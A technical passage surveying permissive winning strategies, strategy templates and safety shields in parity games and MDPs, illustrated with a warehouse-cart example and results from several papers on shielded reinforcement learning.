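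Parity games can express all the other objectives. For a Büchi objective, the target vertices get the number 0 and all others 1. For a co-Büchi objective, the vertices to avoid get 1 and all others 2. Reachability becomes a Büchi objective if play never leaves the target once it arrives.

### Any number of visits, but not infinitely many

Bernet and colleagues give a game with two vertices, numbered 1 and 2, both owned by the system. The system can stay at vertex 2 or move to vertex 1, from which it must return to vertex 2. The system wins if play eventually stays at vertex 2 and loses if play visits vertex 1 infinitely often, because the smallest recurring number is then 1.

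For any number k, let σₖ be the strategy that allows moves to vertex 1 until play has been there k times, and then allows only staying at vertex 2. Every σₖ wins, and each allows more than the one before. A strategy that contained all of them would also allow play to alternate between the two vertices forever, which loses. The loop through u in the earlier three-vertex game causes the same problem.

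This also affects what an agent can learn. Suppose each move to vertex 1 earns a reward of 1, staying and returning earn nothing, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Starting from vertex 2, the best return with at most k visits to vertex 1 is (1 − 0.9²ᵏ)/0.19.

| Visits allowed | Best return |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3.43 |
| 10 | 4.62 |
| 20 | 5.19 |
| unlimited | 5.26, but the system loses |

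Every winning policy earns less than 5.26, and for each one there is another winning policy that earns more. The game therefore has no best winning policy for a shield to preserve.

### Only safety games have a greatest strategy

Bernet and colleagues prove that a parity game with a greatest winning strategy is in effect a safety game. If the system wins every infinite path inside the winning region W, it only has to stay in W to win. Marking the vertices of W as safe and all others as bad then gives a safety game with the same greatest strategy.

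Suppose instead that some infinite path P inside W loses. For every finite beginning of P, the system has a winning strategy that follows this beginning and then switches to a strategy that wins from all of W, switching early if the environment leaves P. This wins because play is still in W at the switch, since the environment cannot leave W, and the finitely many moves before the switch do not change which numbers occur infinitely often. A greatest strategy would have to contain all these strategies. It would then allow every finite beginning of P, and therefore P itself, so it would not be winning.

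A small change to this argument shows that such a game has no maximal winning strategy either, if strategies may use memory. Any strategy that wins from all of W has to forbid some move along P. A new strategy can allow the first forbidden move once and then restart the original strategy from the vertex where the move leads. The new strategy still wins, and it allows more than the original. The press without a camera, by contrast, had several maximal supervisors.

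Any parity game can be turned into a safety game with the same winning region W by marking W as safe, but staying in W may not be enough to win the original game. Both vertices of the two-vertex game are in W, so a shield that only keeps play in W would block no moves. An agent that explores at random under this shield would almost certainly keep returning to vertex 1 and lose.

The theorem also compares strategies with memory. The two-vertex game is not a safety game, but it has only one memoryless winning strategy, which stays at vertex 2 whenever it can. That strategy is therefore the greatest memoryless one.

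### Counting visits to odd numbers

As a substitute for a most permissive strategy, Bernet and colleagues look for a winning strategy that allows every play that any memoryless winning strategy allows. Memoryless strategies are a reasonable standard because the system never needs memory to win a parity game.

Under a memoryless winning strategy, play can visit vertices with an odd number p at most nₚ times without passing a smaller number, where nₚ is the number of vertices that carry p. If play made nₚ + 1 such visits, it would visit one of these vertices twice, and between those two visits it would go round a loop on which p is the smallest number. A memoryless strategy that allows this loop once also allows play to repeat it forever, so the strategy cannot be winning.

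The construction therefore adds a memory with one counter for each odd number, with a limit of nₚ for the number p. All counters start at zero and change when play leaves a vertex:

- After an even number p, every counter for a larger odd number returns to zero.
- After an odd number p, the counter for p goes up by one, and every counter for a larger odd number returns to zero.
- If the counter for p is already at its limit, it returns to zero and the counter for the next smaller odd number goes up instead, as on an odometer. If no smaller counter has room, the memory overflows.

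The published formula for even numbers leaves the counter for p + 1 unchanged. This appears to be a mistake, because the accompanying explanation and the proofs require the counter to reset to zero.

Each position of the new game consists of a vertex and the current counter values, and the only bad event is an overflow. This is a safety game, so the elimination procedure gives its greatest strategy. Every play without overflow wins the parity game. Otherwise, the smallest number that recurs infinitely often would be an odd number p, and from some point on the play would keep visiting p without visiting a smaller number. The counters for p and smaller numbers, read together as one number, would then grow until they overflowed. Every play of a memoryless winning strategy avoids overflow, so the greatest strategy of the safety game contains every memoryless winning strategy.

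In the two-vertex game, only one vertex has an odd number, so there is one counter, with a limit of 1. Starting from vertex 2, the system may stay or go to vertex 1. When it returns from vertex 1, the counter is at 1 and a second visit would overflow it, so the strategy allows only one visit. With a limit of k, the strategy would allow k visits and still win, so designers can raise the limit if they accept a larger memory.

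The same construction can require the warehouse cart to keep driving. If the crossing has the number 0 and all other vertices have the number 1, the cart has to visit the crossing infinitely often. We first remove the corner and the crash, because the environment can force a loss from them. This leaves two vertices with the number 1, the dock and the aisle, so the limit is 2.

If the cart reaches the dock directly from the crossing, the counter is at 0 and the cart may wait once before driving. If it comes through the aisle, the counter is at 1 and the cart must drive immediately. No memoryless winning strategy can allow waiting, because it would then allow waiting forever. A limit of 1 would be too low, since the counter would overflow as soon as a cart that the environment sent through the aisle left the dock. With a higher limit N, the cart may wait N − 1 times after coming directly from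 the crossing and N − 2 times after coming through the aisle.

### One value per vertex

The number of counter settings is the product of (nₚ + 1) over all odd numbers p, so it grows exponentially with the number of odd numbers. If a game has 100 vertices and five odd numbers that each label ten vertices, there are 11⁵ = 161,051 counter settings, and the safety game has about 16 million positions.

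Storing the strategy takes much less space. Bernet and colleagues order the counter settings like multi-digit numbers, with the counter for 1 as the leading digit. If the system can win from a vertex with one setting, it can also win with any lower setting, so it is enough to store the highest winning setting, M(v), for each vertex v. The strategy allows a move from v to w if the setting after leaving v is at most M(w). In the example with 100 vertices, each value takes 18 bits, or 1,800 bits in total. The shield must also track the current setting while it runs.

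An algorithm can compute these values without building the safety game. It starts by giving every vertex the highest possible setting, then lowers the values until nothing changes. To update a vertex, it takes the highest value among the successors if the vertex belongs to the system, and the lowest if it belongs to the environment. It then computes the highest setting with which play could leave the vertex without exceeding that value.

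For the warehouse with a limit of 2, all three values start at 2. Leaving the dock adds 1 to the counter and the crossing allows a counter of up to 2, so the dock's value falls to 1. Leaving the aisle also adds 1 and leads to the dock, so the aisle's value falls to 0. The crossing resets the counter and keeps its value of 2. No value changes after that.

On a game with n vertices and d different numbers, the algorithm takes time O(n^(d/2+1)) and space O(nd log n). Bernet and colleagues point out that it is the same as an algorithm by Marcin Jurdziński for deciding who wins a parity game. When they published, the time bound for finding a permissive strategy was therefore no higher than the best known bound for deciding whether the system could win.

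It is easy to check that a finished table describes a winning strategy. If the algorithm would not lower any of the table's values, the strategy wins wherever the table has a value. But the table may still be too strict. In the two-vertex game, a table with the value 0 for vertex 2 and no winning setting for vertex 1 passes this test but never allows a visit to vertex 1. The correct values are 1 for vertex 2 and 0 for vertex 1. Bernet and colleagues left open whether a program can confirm in polynomial time that a table holds the highest possible values.

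### How small the memory can be

Bernet and colleagues also asked whether a smaller memory could replace the counters. A memory of polynomial size would have led to a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, which researchers had long sought.

*Universal trees grow inside separating automata* (Czerwiński, Daviaud and colleagues, 2018) studies this question using automata that read the numbers along a play and reject the play by entering a bad state. A separating automaton must accept every sequence that can occur in a graph with at most n vertices whose loops all favour the system, and reject every sequence that loses. It may accept or reject the rest. Running the automaton alongside a parity game produces a safety game with the same winner.

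The counters are one such automaton, of size about n^(d/2). In 2017, Calude and colleagues found the first quasi-polynomial algorithm for parity games. It corresponds to a separating automaton of size n^(log₂ d + O(1)), so the exponent grows with the logarithm of d instead of d itself. Czerwiński and colleagues show that the other quasi-polynomial algorithms known at the time also rely on separating automata.

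These smaller automata can replace the counters in a permissive strategy, because the proof that the counter strategy contains every memoryless winning strategy uses only the two requirements on a separating automaton. But the new strategy may allow different additional plays.

Each counter setting can be seen as a path through a tree, with one branching for each odd number. The counters use a tree in which every node has about n branches. But a graph with n vertices needs only n different paths, so its own tree cannot branch widely everywhere. The savings come from using a universal tree, which contains every tree of the given height with at most n leaves and can be much smaller than the full tree.

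Czerwiński and colleagues prove that the states of any such automaton contain a universal tree, and that universal trees cannot have polynomial size. For n = 1,024 and d = 20, the counters have about 10³⁰ settings. The best known universal tree has at most about 720 million leaves, and no universal tree can have fewer than 92,378. *Parity games and universal graphs* (2018) gives a different proof of the quasi-polynomial lower bound.

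The result rules out a polynomial-size memory that works for all games of a given size. A designer may still find a smaller memory for a particular game, as in the warehouse, where one counter with three settings is enough. The result also does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that does not use separating automata.

### Games that need memory

In a Muller game, the winner depends on which vertices the play visits infinitely often. The system may need memory to win, so a strategy that contains all memoryless winning strategies is no longer a useful goal.

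*Down the Borel Hierarchy* (Neider, Rabinovich and Zimmermann, 2014) illustrates this with three vertices in a row, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The system moves from the middle vertex to either end. At each end, the environment can stay or return to the middle. The system wins if play eventually stays at one end or keeps visiting all three vertices. It can win by choosing the two ends in turn, but it has to remember which one it chose last. A memoryless strategy that allows both ends also allows the system to choose the same end every time, which loses if the environment always returns to the middle.

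Neider and his co-authors use a score to decide what a permissive strategy should contain. The score of a set of vertices is the number of times play has visited the whole set since it last left it. In the example, if play goes from the middle to vertex 0, stays there once and returns, the set {0, 1} has a score of 2, because play has visited each vertex twice. The system then has to go to vertex 2, which resets the score. If it went to vertex 0 again, the environment could return to the middle and raise the score to 3.

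In every Muller game that the system can win, it can keep the scores of all losing sets at 2 or below. Reaching a score of 3 can therefore serve as the bad event in a safety game. The greatest strategy of this game contains every strategy that keeps those scores at 2 or below. Neider and colleagues call a winning strategy permissive if it contains all of these strategies.

It is still not the greatest winning strategy of the Muller game. For example, the system could go to vertex 0 twice in a row, alternate from then on, and still win. The safety game can also be very large. Their bound for n vertices is (n!)³, which is about 5 × 10¹⁹ for ten vertices.

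In general, a designer replaces the liveness objective with a stricter safety condition that guarantees a win and that the system can satisfy from everywhere in the original winning region. Neider and colleagues list such conditions for many objectives.

| Objective | Stricter safety condition |
|---|---|
| Büchi | Play never takes more than k steps to visit the target again, where k is the number of vertices outside the target |
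| Co-Büchi | Play visits each vertex it should eventually avoid at most once |
| Parity | Play visits each odd number p at most nₚ times before passing a smaller number |
| Answering every request eventually | Play answers every request within n·r·2^(r+1) steps, where r is the number of request types |
| Muller | No losing set reaches a score of 3 |

These limits are large enough for the system to win, but not always useful in practice. With 50 vertices and three request types, the limit for an answer is 2,400 steps. A designer may prefer a shorter deadline and solve the resulting safety game to check whether the system can meet it. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) uses conditions on edges instead of fixed limits. Its conditions for Büchi games cover infinitely many winning strategies, though not all of them.

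### Charging for blocked moves

A different approach gives every strategy a numerical score, so that any two strategies are comparable. Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, assign a charge to each of the system's moves. Whenever play reaches a system vertex, the strategy pays the charges of all the moves it blocks there. The penalty of a play is the long-run average charge per step, or infinity if the play loses:

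penalty = lim sup (charges over the first n steps)/n.

The penalty of a strategy is the highest penalty of any play it allows, and the aim is to make this as low as possible.

For the cart that has to keep driving, suppose each blocked move carries a penalty of 1. With a counter limit of 3, the cart may wait twice if it comes directly from the crossing and once if it comes through the aisle. In the worst play, the environment always sends the cart to the aisle and the cart always waits as long as it may. The play then repeats four steps: crossing, aisle, dock, dock. The strategy blocks the shortcut at the aisle and waiting on the second step at the dock. This adds up to 2 every four steps, so the strategy's average penalty is 1/2 per step.

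| Strategy | Longest wait allowed at the dock | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Always drive | 0 steps | 2/3 |
| Counter limit 2 | 1 step | 2/3 |
| Counter limit 3 | 2 steps | 1/2 |
| Counter limit 5 | 4 steps | 1/3 |
| Counter limit 100 | 99 steps | 1/3 |

The average penalty per step cannot fall below 1/3. The environment can send the cart to the aisle every time, where the strategy has to block the shortcut, and a cart that never waits reaches the aisle every three steps. Forcing the cart to wait would spread this penalty over more steps, but the strategy would have to block driving, which adds a penalty of 1 for each extra step.

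If blocking the shortcut added no penalty, a strategy with limit N would have a penalty of 1/(N + 1). Raising the limit would then always lower the penalty, but no fixed limit would bring it to 0. A strategy that raises its limit after every drive would reach 0, but it would need infinite memory to keep count. Bouyer and colleagues give a similar example and prove that a strategy with the lowest possible penalty always exists. This does not contradict the theorem about greatest strategies, because a strategy with the lowest penalty need not contain the others.

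### Computing the lowest penalty

Bouyer and colleagues translate the problem into a mean-payoff parity game, in which the system has to satisfy a parity objective and also maximise its long-run average payoff. At a vertex in the new game, the system chooses which set of moves to allow and incurs a penalty for the moves it blocks. The opponent then picks any move from the set. The opponent represents both the agent and the environment, because the strategy has to work for every allowed choice. The translation doubles each penalty because one step of the original game becomes two.

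A vertex with 20 outgoing moves has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 possible sets of allowed moves. A second translation avoids this growth by going through the moves one at a time. The system allows or blocks each move, and the opponent may select an allowed move and later switch to another allowed move. Once the system has gone through all the moves, play follows the opponent's final selection. For a vertex with 20 moves, this adds at most about 1,300 positions.

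The second translation shows that deciding whether some winning strategy has a penalty of at most x is in NP ∩ coNP. Either answer therefore has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. If the answer is no, for example, the proof can be a memoryless strategy for the opponent. Deciding who wins an ordinary parity game, which has no penalties, is in the same class.

Bouyer and colleagues' algorithm for computing the lowest penalty takes time O(nᵈ⁺³·|E|·W), where |E| is the number of edges and W is the largest charge. This is polynomial if d is fixed and every charge is 1. The method has a counterpart for Markov decision processes, where the guarantee concerns probabilities.

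### What the penalty ignores

A long-run average is unaffected by anything that happens only finitely often. A strategy that blocked every move but one for the first million steps and then switched to a better strategy would have the same penalty as the better strategy. But an agent that trained for only those million steps would never have a choice of moves.

The penalty also depends only on the worst play. In the warehouse, a limit of 100 allows much longer waits than a limit of 5, but both strategies have a penalty of 1/3. If waiting at the dock sometimes earned a large reward, the agent could do much better with the higher limit.

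A strategy can even have a lower penalty than another strategy that contains it. This happens in the original safety game, where the cart does not have to drive, if the charge for blocking the shortcut is raised to 4. The most permissive strategy σ\* then incurs a charge of 4 every three steps if the cart keeps driving and the environment keeps sending it to the aisle, so its penalty is 4/3. The strategy σ₁, which always waits at the dock, blocks driving at every step and has a penalty of 1. Minimising the penalty would therefore select σ₁ over σ\*, although σ\* allows every play that σ₁ allows.

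## Strategy templates and shields for liveness

The fixed limits of the counter construction, for example on how often the cart may wait at the dock, exclude winning strategies that wait longer. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* avoids fixed limits by describing a whole set of winning strategies through three kinds of condition on the system's edges:

- Play never takes an unsafe edge.
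- Play takes a co-live edge only finitely often.
- A live group is a set of edges. If play visits the starting vertex of any of them infinitely often, it also takes some edge of the group infinitely often.

A strategy follows the template if all its plays meet these conditions. The template is winning if every strategy that follows it wins from the whole winning region W.

In a safety game, the template needs only unsafe edges, which are the system's edges that lead out of W. A strategy follows the template exactly when it uses only moves of σ\*, the most permissive strategy, so the template contains every winning strategy and no others.

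For liveness objectives, a template is a set of strategies rather than a single nondeterministic strategy. A condition that a move be taken only finitely often does not determine which moves are allowed after a given path, so the theorem that no greatest strategy exists does not apply to templates. The objective describes all winning strategies but does not specify which moves to choose at a given vertex. Templates exclude some winning strategies so that a controller can follow their conditions locally.

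### A template by hand

Suppose the warehouse has a charger, and the cart must visit the aisle or the charger infinitely often. At the dock it can now wait, drive to the crossing, take a detour straight to the aisle, or go to the charger. From the charger it can only return to the dock. Everything else is as before, so the environment still decides whether the crossing leads to the dock or the aisle.

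The template takes four steps to build:

1. Solve the game. W consists of the dock, the crossing, the aisle and the charger. The shortcut leaves W, so it is an unsafe edge.
2. Start with the two targets and add every vertex whose moves all lead into the set. There are none yet, because the dock has other moves and the crossing may lead to the dock.
3. Add every system vertex with at least one move into the set, and make these moves a live group. This adds the dock, with the group {detour, charge}.
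4. Repeat. Both moves from the crossing now lead into the set, so the crossing joins without a new condition, and the set covers W.

The cart must therefore never take the shortcut, and if it is at the dock infinitely often, it must take the detour or charge infinitely often.

A program can extract one strategy by deleting all unsafe and co-live edges and cycling through the remaining moves at each vertex. At the dock, the cart then waits, drives, takes the detour, charges and starts again. A second strategy always charges and needs no memory. The template also contains a strategy that waits once before the first charge, twice before the second and so on, which no fixed counter limit allows.

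### What the templates leave out

Suppose the cart drives whenever it has just come from the aisle or the charger, and takes the detour whenever the environment has just sent it back from the crossing. This strategy wins. But if the environment always lets the cart through, play repeats dock, crossing, aisle forever, and the cart never charges or takes the detour. The strategy does not follow the template, because only the cart's own moves count as progress.

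Co-Büchi templates also exclude some winning strategies. In the original warehouse, suppose the objective is to enter the aisle only finitely often. The cart can be sure of avoiding the aisle only by staying at the dock, so driving is a co-live edge. A cart that drives until the environment first sends it to the aisle, and then waits forever, also wins. But if the environment always sends it back to the dock, the cart drives infinitely often, which the template forbids.

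The published co-Büchi pseudocode needs a small correction. Read literally, it also marks waiting at the dock as co-live, which leaves the cart no move it may repeat forever. In each round, the algorithm should add co-live edges only at the vertices new in that round.

Parity templates combine all three conditions and can exclude even simple winning strategies. In the cart example, let the crossing have number 0, the aisle 1 and the dock 2. The cart wins if the smallest recurring number is even, so it can win by driving again and again, which gives 0, or by waiting forever, which gives 2. The algorithm starts with 0, the number that takes precedence, and finds that the cart can reach the crossing from everywhere. It then makes driving a live group and stops, which rules out waiting forever. The counter construction would keep the waiting strategy, because it contains every memoryless winning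 strategy. Although templates allow longer delays than counters, they can therefore exclude strategies that counters keep.

Computing a template takes no longer in the worst case than solving the game with the corresponding standard algorithm. For n vertices and m edges, the time is O(m) for safety objectives and O(nm) for Büchi and co-Büchi objectives. For parity objectives it is n^(d+O(1)), where d is the highest priority, which matches Zielonka's classical algorithm but is slower than the quasi-polynomial ones. According to *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, Joachim Klein, Christel Baier and Sascha Klüppelholz developed templates that capture all winning strategies, but these take more computation and lose many solutions when a designer combines several objectives.

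### Combining templates

A designer who adds a requirement can compute a template for it separately and impose both sets of conditions. Any strategy that follows both templates satisfies both objectives, but there may be no such strategy. A vertex is in conflict if

- all its outgoing edges are unsafe or co-live, or
- it has edges in some live group, and all of these are unsafe or co-live.

The template for a single objective never has conflicts. After combining templates, the algorithm checks every vertex for conflicts. If it finds none, the combined template wins from every vertex where the system can win each objective separately. Otherwise, it adds to every objective the requirement that play visit the conflicting vertices only finitely often, and recomputes all the templates.

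This repair can fail even when a solution exists. The template for the parity objective above makes driving a live group. Adding the requirement that the cart visit the crossing only finitely often makes driving co-live as well, which creates a conflict at the dock. The algorithm then requires the cart to leave the dock for good, but the environment can always send it back, so the algorithm reports that the system cannot win from anywhere. Waiting at the dock forever would satisfy both original objectives, but the first template had already excluded that strategy.

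For k parity objectives with priorities up to 2d + 1, combining and repairing the templates takes time O(kn²ᵈ⁺³). The table compares the prototype PeSTel with GenZiel, an exact algorithm for several parity objectives. The games come from a competition for synthesis tools, and the larger set adds randomly generated objectives.

| Games | How objectives arrive | Mean time, PeSTel | Mean time, GenZiel | Games where PeSTel was faster |
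|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 converted games | all at once | 343 ms | 64 ms | 74% |
| over 1,400 games with random objectives | all at once | 60 ms | 47 ms | 93% |
| the same games | one at a time | 91 ms | 208 ms | 97% |

When all objectives are known from the start, PeSTel is usually faster than GenZiel but has a higher mean running time, because it is slow on games that the system cannot win from anywhere. Its advantage is clearest when objectives arrive one at a time, since GenZiel has to start again after each one. PeSTel exceeded the ten-second limit once with all objectives given together and twice with objectives added one by one. It never returned too small a winning region, so failures like the one at the dock seem rare, at least for random objectives.

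Templates also help when a move becomes unavailable. If the charger breaks down, a cart that always charges has no plan left, but the template still allows it to take the detour every time. The program marks the broken move as unsafe, checks for conflicts, and solves the game again only if it finds one. In tests on over 200 games, most had no conflict even when 30 percent of the edges were faulty.

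### Shifting the probabilities of a learned policy

A shield can block unsafe edges, but it cannot enforce a live group by blocking edges, because no finite number of waits at the dock violates the condition. The shield in *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), called a STAR, instead makes the required actions gradually more likely. It adjusts a policy that has already been trained, and it handles all ω-regular objectives, which are those that a finite automaton can express and that reduce to parity games. It requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities or the rewards.

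The policy proposes a probability for each action in the current state. With an enforcement parameter g and a threshold θ, the shield changes these probabilities as follows:

1. It sets the probability of every unsafe action to 0.
2. From each co-live action, it subtracts g times the number of times the agent has already taken that action in this state.
3. To each action in a live group, it adds g times the number of visits to the group's starting states since the agent last took an action from the group.
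4. It replaces negative values with 0 and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
5. It removes every action whose probability is now at most θ, and rescales again.

Suppose a learned policy for the cart with the charger waits at the dock with probability 0.7, drives with 0.2, and takes the detour or charges with 0.05 each. With g = 0.1 and θ = 0.04, the shield produces these probabilities:

| Earlier visits to the dock since the last detour or charge | Wait | Drive | Detour | Charge |
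|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 83 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the shield, the cart takes the detour or charges within five visits with probability 0.88, compared with 0.41 without it. Either action resets the count to zero. The threshold sets a hard deadline, because after 83 visits only these two required actions remain. Without a threshold, the cart would still take one of them with probability 1, but it could in principle postpone doing so forever.

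The probability of a co-live action falls instead of rising. If driving were co-live and the policy proposed it with probability 0.2, step 2 would subtract the full 0.2 after two drives, and the cart could never drive from the dock again.

Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy follows the template, so every run that starts in the winning region satisfies the objective. The proof assumes that the policy gives every action some positive probability, which a small random perturbation can ensure. The designer can compute the template from a game where an opponent controls the random outcomes, and the guarantee then covers every possible run. Keeping the outcomes random allows a more permissive template, but the guarantee then holds only with probability 1. In the warehouse, if the crossing is random, repeated driving eventually takes the cart to the aisle, so it no longer needs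 the detour or the charger.

### When to press

A minimally interfering safety shield intervenes only when a violation could otherwise become unavoidable. With a liveness objective, this never happens while play stays inside W, because the cart can still start visiting the charger regularly however long it has waited. By the safety standard, it is therefore always too early to push the cart to charge, but a shield that never does so cannot guarantee regular visits.

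Anand and colleagues therefore judge interference by how much the shield changes the likely course of events. They show that for any number of steps and any tolerance ε, if g and θ are small enough, the shield keeps the probability of every history of that length that can still lead to success within ε of its original value. For example, the learned policy alone waits ten times in a row at the dock with probability 2.8 percent. The shield lowers this to 2.6 percent with g = 0.001 and to below 0.01 percent with g = 0.1.

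No setting is the least intrusive one that keeps the guarantee. Halving any positive g makes the shield less intrusive and preserves the guarantee, but g = 0 removes the guarantee. The operator therefore has to decide how much delay is acceptable.

A second result is that, if the template has only live groups, the expected average difference between the original and shielded action probabilities over an infinite run can be made as small as desired. This guarantee does not extend to templates with unsafe or co-live actions, because the shield must eventually remove those actions however small g is.

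If the system can win from every state, suitable shield parameters keep the expected discounted return within any chosen distance of the original policy's return. This works because early rewards dominate the discounted return, and a shield with these parameters barely changes the early steps. This fits the earlier two-vertex game, where winning policies can come arbitrarily close to a return of 5.26 but never reach it.

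Long-run average reward requires more, because every later interruption counts as much as the first. For Büchi objectives, Anand and colleagues also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Under that assumption, a policy that gives every action positive probability already visits the target infinitely often with probability 1, so the shield's practical contribution is to make the visits more frequent. The paper's claim that some choice of parameters achieves any desired frequency up to 1 cannot be right as stated, because its definition of frequency divides by the number of states. Even without this division, the cart can spend at most half its steps at targets, because it has to return to the dock after every visit.

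### Changing the shield while it runs

An operator can change g at any time, for example raising it when the battery is low and lowering it when the cart has urgent work. The operator can also add an objective by combining its template with the current one. The guarantee carries over if the current state lies in the winning region of the combined template. This condition is often easy to satisfy for robots that can always retrace their steps. If an action fails permanently, the shield treats it as unsafe.

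Anand and colleagues tested the method on 383 randomly generated grids between 5 × 5 and 13 × 13 cells. A robot first learned to maximise its average reward without knowing about a target region that it also had to keep visiting. The rewards were far from the target in 189 grids and close to it in 194. Each run lasted 100,000 steps. They compared the method with a simple one that made the learned policy more random.

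For a similar average reward, the robot visited the target much more often with the STAR than with the random method, which could not raise the frequency above a low level. A larger g led to more visits and less reward, and the trade-off was steeper when the target was far from the rewards. The paper reports these results as averaged curves and does not compare the STAR with the two closest published shields, because their software was not accessible. A second test used a simulated spacecraft that had learned to land safely, but not necessarily on its landing pad. The shield added the requirement to land on the pad, but the paper documents this test with recordings and gives no success rates.

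### When both players move at once

In January 2026, *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* extended templates to games in which the system and the environment choose their actions simultaneously. Winning such games can require randomness. Suppose a robot in a two-lane corridor has to get past another robot that is trying to block it. Both choose a lane at the same time, and if they choose the same one, they try again. The blocker can match any fixed sequence of choices, but a robot that picks each lane with probability one half gets past with probability 1.

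Giving every choice positive probability is not enough for liveness. Suppose the robot picks the right lane with probability 1/4 on the first attempt, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Against a blocker that always picks the left lane, the robot has probability 1/2 of never getting past. If the probabilities are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it gets past with probability 1, because their sum is infinite, whereas the sum in the first case is finite.

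The new templates include this in their conditions. For each action the opponent might choose, a live group lists the system's actions that would then make progress. Each visit contributes the lowest total probability that the strategy gives to any of these lists, and over infinitely many visits these contributions must sum to infinity. For co-live actions, the probabilities must have a finite sum over all visits to a recurring state. Co-Büchi templates now also need live groups, because the system may have to randomise to reach the region where it can stay.

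The method covers safety, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, but not parity objectives in general. Its Büchi and co-Büchi templates again leave out some winning strategies. To test their tool, the researchers converted 171 turn-based games, which changes how the players interact. The tool was noticeably slower than PeSTel.

To measure conflicts, they took four of these games and added random objectives, with 100 samples for each number and size of objectives. Adding one Büchi objective to an existing Büchi template caused a conflict in at most 36 percent of samples. Conflicts were more common with several added objectives or with co-Büchi objectives. Conflicts matter more here than in the turn-based experiments, where the algorithm could try to repair them, because here the combined template has a guarantee only if it is conflict-free.

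The researchers also used the freedom within a template to speed up a robot that had to enter a marked area alone while another robot moved at the same time. Choosing between the two directions with equal probability generally took three steps. In 10,000 simulated runs per setting, a robot that adjusted its probabilities to its opponent's observed behavior could need noticeably fewer steps, depending on how the opponent moved and how quickly the robot adapted. Because it still followed the template, it was still guaranteed to reach the area with probability 1.

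## Shields that accept a small probability of failure

Because a classical shield ignores probabilities, it works badly when every action carries some risk. Suppose the warehouse cart's brakes fail with probability 0.0001 each time it drives, causing a crash. The most permissive safe strategy then keeps the cart at the dock forever. If a falling box could also hit a waiting cart, W would be empty and no classical shield would exist.

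Under a probabilistic requirement, a policy is instead safe if its probability of failure (ever reaching a bad state) is at most a safety threshold ν. Two quantities help to judge an action. V_min(s) is the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from state s. Q_min(s, a) is the probability of failure if the agent takes action a in s and then acts as safely as possible.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) extends the classical shield to this setting by allowing only the safest actions in each state, which are those for which Q_min(s, a) = V_min(s). This shield exists for every finite MDP, but raising the threshold does not make it allow more actions.

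### Checking one action at a time

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) used probabilistic model checking, which computes such probabilities from a model, to keep track of safety during learning. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Their δ-shield allows an action if

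δ · Q_min(s, a) ≤ V_min(s), with 0 ≤ δ ≤ 1.

The shield allows only the safest actions when δ = 1 and every action when δ = 0. When δ = 0.5, it allows actions that carry up to twice the lowest attainable risk.

This check does not limit the total risk. In an example by Heck and colleagues, the agent passes through three stages. At each of the first two, it chooses between a harmless action and a risky one that fails with probability 0.1. The third stage has a single action, which also fails with probability 0.1. The lowest attainable risk is therefore 0.1 at every stage. Taking one risky action and then playing safe gives a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is less than twice the minimum, so a δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows the risky action at both stages. An agent that takes both fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which exceeds a threshold of 0.2 even though either risky action alone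 would not.

Even a single action can exceed the threshold. If the safest action has a risk of 0.2 and another has a risk of 0.3, the same δ-shield allows both, although only the first meets a threshold of 0.2. The shield can also be too strict, because when the safest action has no risk, it blocks every action with any risk, even if no policy could exceed the threshold. An additive version avoids this by limiting the difference between an action's risk and the safest action's risk instead of their ratio.

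The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* compares Q_min(s, a) with a fixed limit instead. If no action in a state meets the limit, it allows the least risky ones. In the warehouse, the shortcut crashes with probability 0.01 and the cart can avoid any further risk afterwards, so a limit of 0.05 allows the shortcut on every visit to the aisle. The total risk of a crash reaches 5.9 percent after six shortcuts and 63 percent after 100. To keep the total below 5 percent, a shield would have to count the shortcuts the cart has already taken.

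### Why no shield can be both safe and most permissive

Memory alone does not solve the problem. The main theorem of Heck and colleagues concerns shields that may use the whole history. Such a shield receives the states and actions so far, the probabilities with which the agent chose those actions, and the agent's next proposal. It can execute the proposal or replace it. They consider two properties:

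- Strong safety: whatever policy the agent proposes, the policy that the shield actually executes is safe.
- Strong permissiveness: the shield never changes a choice of a policy that is already safe.

The classical shield has both properties when ν = 0, but for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, some MDP has no shield with both.

The proof needs only two gates. The cart goes to the left or right gate, each with probability 0.5. At either gate it can stop, which is safe, or drive on, which always causes a crash. The threshold is 0.5.

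| Policy | At the left gate | At the right gate | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | drive on | stop | 0.5, safe |
| B | stop | drive on | 0.5, safe |
| C | drive on | drive on | 1, unsafe |

If the agent follows policy C, a safe shield has to intervene at one or both gates. If it intervenes at the left gate, it also intervenes against policy A, because A and C have the same history there and propose the same action. But A is safe, so the shield is not strongly permissive. If it intervenes at the right gate, the same argument applies to B.

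The example also works with lower thresholds. For ν = 0.1, the cart could crash immediately with probability 0.05, reach each gate with probability 0.05, and otherwise finish safely. Driving on at one gate raises the crash probability to exactly 0.1, and driving on at both raises it to 0.15.

Heck and colleagues call the underlying mechanism history mixing. A policy is a mixture of a set of policies if every history it can produce, including its choice probabilities, is also a history of some policy in the set. Policy C is a mixture of A and B because it looks like A to an observer at the left gate and like B to an observer at the right gate. Any shield that allows a set of policies also allows all their mixtures, because every history it receives from a mixture could also have come from a policy in the set.

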